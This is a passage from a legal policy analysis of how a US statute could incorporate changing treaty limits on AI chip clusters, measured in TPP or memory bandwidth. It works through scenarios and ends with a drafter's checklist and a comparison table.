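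An owner with exactly eight H100s could seem to be over the limit because sources score the chip differently. The online draft scores an H100 at 15,840 TPP, but Scher and colleagues score it at 15,824. If the treaty body multiplied the lower score by eight, it would publish a limit of 126,592. An owner who used the higher score would get 126,720, which is 128 over. The Secretary can prevent this by publishing an official score for each chip model along with the limit.

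### Case two: an emergency order that lapses

On day 0 the Director-General uses the emergency power in the draft treaty to lower the limit from sixteen to eight without waiting for the Council. The Council does nothing, and on day 30 the limit returns to sixteen.

The order has no effect under the fixed definition or the dated reference. The United States is in breach for 30 days, and the laboratory carries on as before.

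A rule made as quickly as the nerve agent rule would arrive on day 214, 184 days after the order lapsed. By then the treaty's limit would be sixteen again, and the statute requires the Secretary to conform to the limit "in force". If she published a limit of eight anyway, the laboratory would very probably win a court challenge, because she would be departing from the treaty. If she dropped the rule, the only result would be the 30-day breach.

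Faster officials would not solve the problem. According to JD Supra, which carries law firms' updates, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China, and the Commerce Department issued the rule on 15 January 2026. That change took 38 days even though the President wanted it. At that pace, the rule in this example would still have come eight days after the emergency order lapsed.

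Under the reference as amended, the laboratory has to declare its chips from day 0 to day 30. Prosecutors could in theory charge it for not doing so, but the charge would probably fail. The laboratory could object that no American official had announced the limit, and that a single international official had decided what counted as a federal crime. The government would also need a clause preserving liability after day 30, because prosecutors are unlikely to finish a case by then.

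Under the combined clause, the Secretary publishes the order by day 7, and the laboratory may not move its chips until day 30. It can face charges if it splits them up to escape the limit, but not for failing to declare them. The United States still falls short of its treaty duty to have the chips in a declared facility at once.

If the Council approved the order on day 20, the Secretary would publish the approval by day 27, and the laboratory would have to declare its chips from then. Civil penalties would start by day 87 and criminal liability by day 207. Under the update by rule, the duty to declare would only start a week after that.

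### Case three: memory bandwidth replaces TPP

In the third case, the treaty limit again starts at the equivalent of sixteen H100s, but the treaty body then decides that TPP no longer identifies the clusters that matter. From day 180 it replaces the old limit with a total memory bandwidth of 26,800 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its main memory. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the new limit equals eight H100s. The laboratory's twelve H100s total 40,200 gigabytes per second, which exceeds the limit.

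The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses a measure of this kind. In its January export rule, BIS (2026) called it "total DRAM bandwidth", which JD Supra explains as the combined bandwidth between a chip and its dynamic random access memory, the usual type of main memory. The American measure applies to single chips, so a treaty would have to add up the figures for all the chips in a cluster.

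The draft treaties have already changed the measure once. The online draft counts only computing capacity. The later version by Scher and colleagues also covers a cluster if its chips have more combined memory than sixteen H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes, because the drafters wanted to prevent illicit training spread across several small sets of chips. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes between them, so only the later version would cover them. A dated reference to the later treaty would include the memory test, but the fixed definition above would not.

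Under either the fixed definition or the dated reference, domestic law keeps the old TPP limit after the treaty switches to bandwidth. The laboratory's 190,080 TPP is below that limit, so it stays uncovered, and the United States is in breach from day 180.

The update by rule fails more awkwardly. The Secretary "shall" conform to the treaty's limit, but the statute lets her set only a figure in TPP. She could try to convert the new limit to TPP, but the result depends on which chip she uses for the conversion.

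| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP of a set that reaches 26,800 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | 126,720 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | 88,440 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 15,866 |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest. If the Secretary chose the H100's figure, a set of seven H20s would stay outside American law even though the treaty covered it. If she chose the H20's, an owner of two H100s would have to declare them though the treaty did not require it, and would have a good chance of persuading a court that the rule did not "conform" to the treaty. If she left the figure alone, the laboratory would remain free and the breach would continue until Congress acted.

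The reference as amended follows the switch on day 180, because it covers changes to the treaty's "definitions" and not only to its threshold. The laboratory must declare its chips, and so must the owner of seven H20s, which together reach 28,000 gigabytes per second. Before the change, those seven cards came to about a fifteenth of the limit. The owner could argue that Congress had adopted future numbers but not a new kind of measurement. Under the current test the government would probably still win, if the court accepted the reference at all. A court that asked whether Congress had chosen the policy itself might side with the owner.

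Under the combined clause, the new limit applies from day 180 because Congress listed memory bandwidth and set a range for it. The owner of seven H20s can still complain about the result, but not that Congress never approved memory bandwidth as a measure. The clause would fail if the treaty body chose a measure Congress had not listed, such as the speed of connections between chips. The Secretary would then have no valid number to publish, the old limit would stand, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

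The online draft's annotations suggest that negotiators could use different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly technology changes it. They could let the Council lower a threshold quickly but require a longer delay before it replaced the measure the threshold is based on, so that Congress had time to add the new measure to its list.

### Case four: the limit rises

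After case one, the limit is eight H100-equivalents. The treaty body then raises it to 32, or 506,880 TPP, again effective 180 days after its notice. A second owner, a company with 24 H100s (380,160 TPP), has been subject to the treaty from the start.

The fixed definition and the dated reference both keep the limit at sixteen. The company still has to make a declaration, and the laboratory still doesn't. The United States is not in breach, because the draft treaty doesn't stop a government from monitoring smaller clusters than it has to. The problem is instead a complaint to Congress that foreign competitors with the same chips no longer have to admit inspectors. A lawsuit would probably fail, because the statute clearly covers the company.

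The draft that refers to the treaty's definition "as amended" releases both owners on day 180, which is a failure only if Congress wanted to keep some control over its own limit.

Under the update by rule, "conform" applies to increases as well as cuts. If the Secretary took 214 days again, the laboratory would have to keep declaring its chips until day 394, though the treaty had released it on day 180. Prosecutors could still charge it for failing to declare them, because a rule stays in force until the agency changes it. But this time the delay harms chip owners, who could ask a court to order the Secretary to act. The lawsuits that "shall" makes possible would therefore tend to speed up increases more than cuts. The H200 rule suggests that officials may also need less encouragement to loosen a limit than to tighten one.

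The combined clause raises the domestic threshold with the treaty's, up to a limit of sixteen. From day 180 the laboratory is no longer covered, but the company with 24 H100s still is. If Congress wanted 60 days to consider increases before they took effect, the Secretary could report this one when she published it on day 7. The wait would end on day 67, well before the change took effect.

### A drafter's checklist

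1. List every way the treaty body can change the limit, and state which of them count in domestic law.
2. Refer to the treaty's "definitions" if the number stands in an article. A reference to "the annex" would miss it.
3. Name the version of the treaty text that the statute starts from, especially if Congress may vote before the treaty enters into force.
4. Make the notice to governments the event that starts the official's deadline, so that she can use the treaty's own delay to publish the change.
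5. Give her a number of days, and decide what happens if she misses the deadline.
6. List the permitted measures, and give each one its own band. Provide for a treaty limit that falls outside the band or uses an unlisted measure.
7. Have her publish a score for each model of chip, so that owners near the limit can tell which side they are on.
8. Treat emergency orders separately. Require owners to leave their chips in place, end the duty when the order lapses, and give a repeated order no effect until the Council votes.
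9. Set separate starting dates for declarations, civil penalties and criminal liability, and preserve liability for earlier violations after a limit changes.
10. Say which sales and transfers an owner may use to get below a new limit.
11. Decide whether increases apply in full, only up to a cap, or only after Congress has had time to object.
12. Freeze the definition on the last day of membership if the United States withdraws.

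The table gives the day each duty starts or ends, counted from the treaty body's notice or, in the emergency case, from the order. It assumes that Congress passes no new statute and that the update by rule takes 214 days.

| Draft | Limit falls from sixteen to eight | Emergency order lapses after 30 days | Memory bandwidth replaces TPP | Limit rises from eight to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Laboratory never has to declare; treaty breach from day 180 | No effect; treaty breach for 30 days | No effect; treaty breach from day 180 | No breach; company with 24 H100s stays covered at sixteen |
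| Dated reference | Same as the fixed definition | Same | Same | Same |
| Reference as amended | Laboratory must declare from day 180 and can face charges at once | Must declare from day 0 to day 30, but a charge would probably be unenforceable | Must declare from day 180; open to a court challenge | Both owners free from day 180 |
| Update by rule | Must declare from day 394; treaty breach for 214 days | Rule arrives 184 days after the lapse, and a court challenge would very probably succeed | Secretary cannot follow; treaty breach, or a successful challenge if she converts the limit | Laboratory stays covered until day 394 and can sue |
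| Combined clause | Must declare from day 180; civil penalties from day 240, criminal charges from day 360 | May not move its chips from day 7 to day 30; the treaty duty is only partly met | Must declare from day 180 | Laboratory free from day 180; company with 24 H100s stays covered at sixteen |
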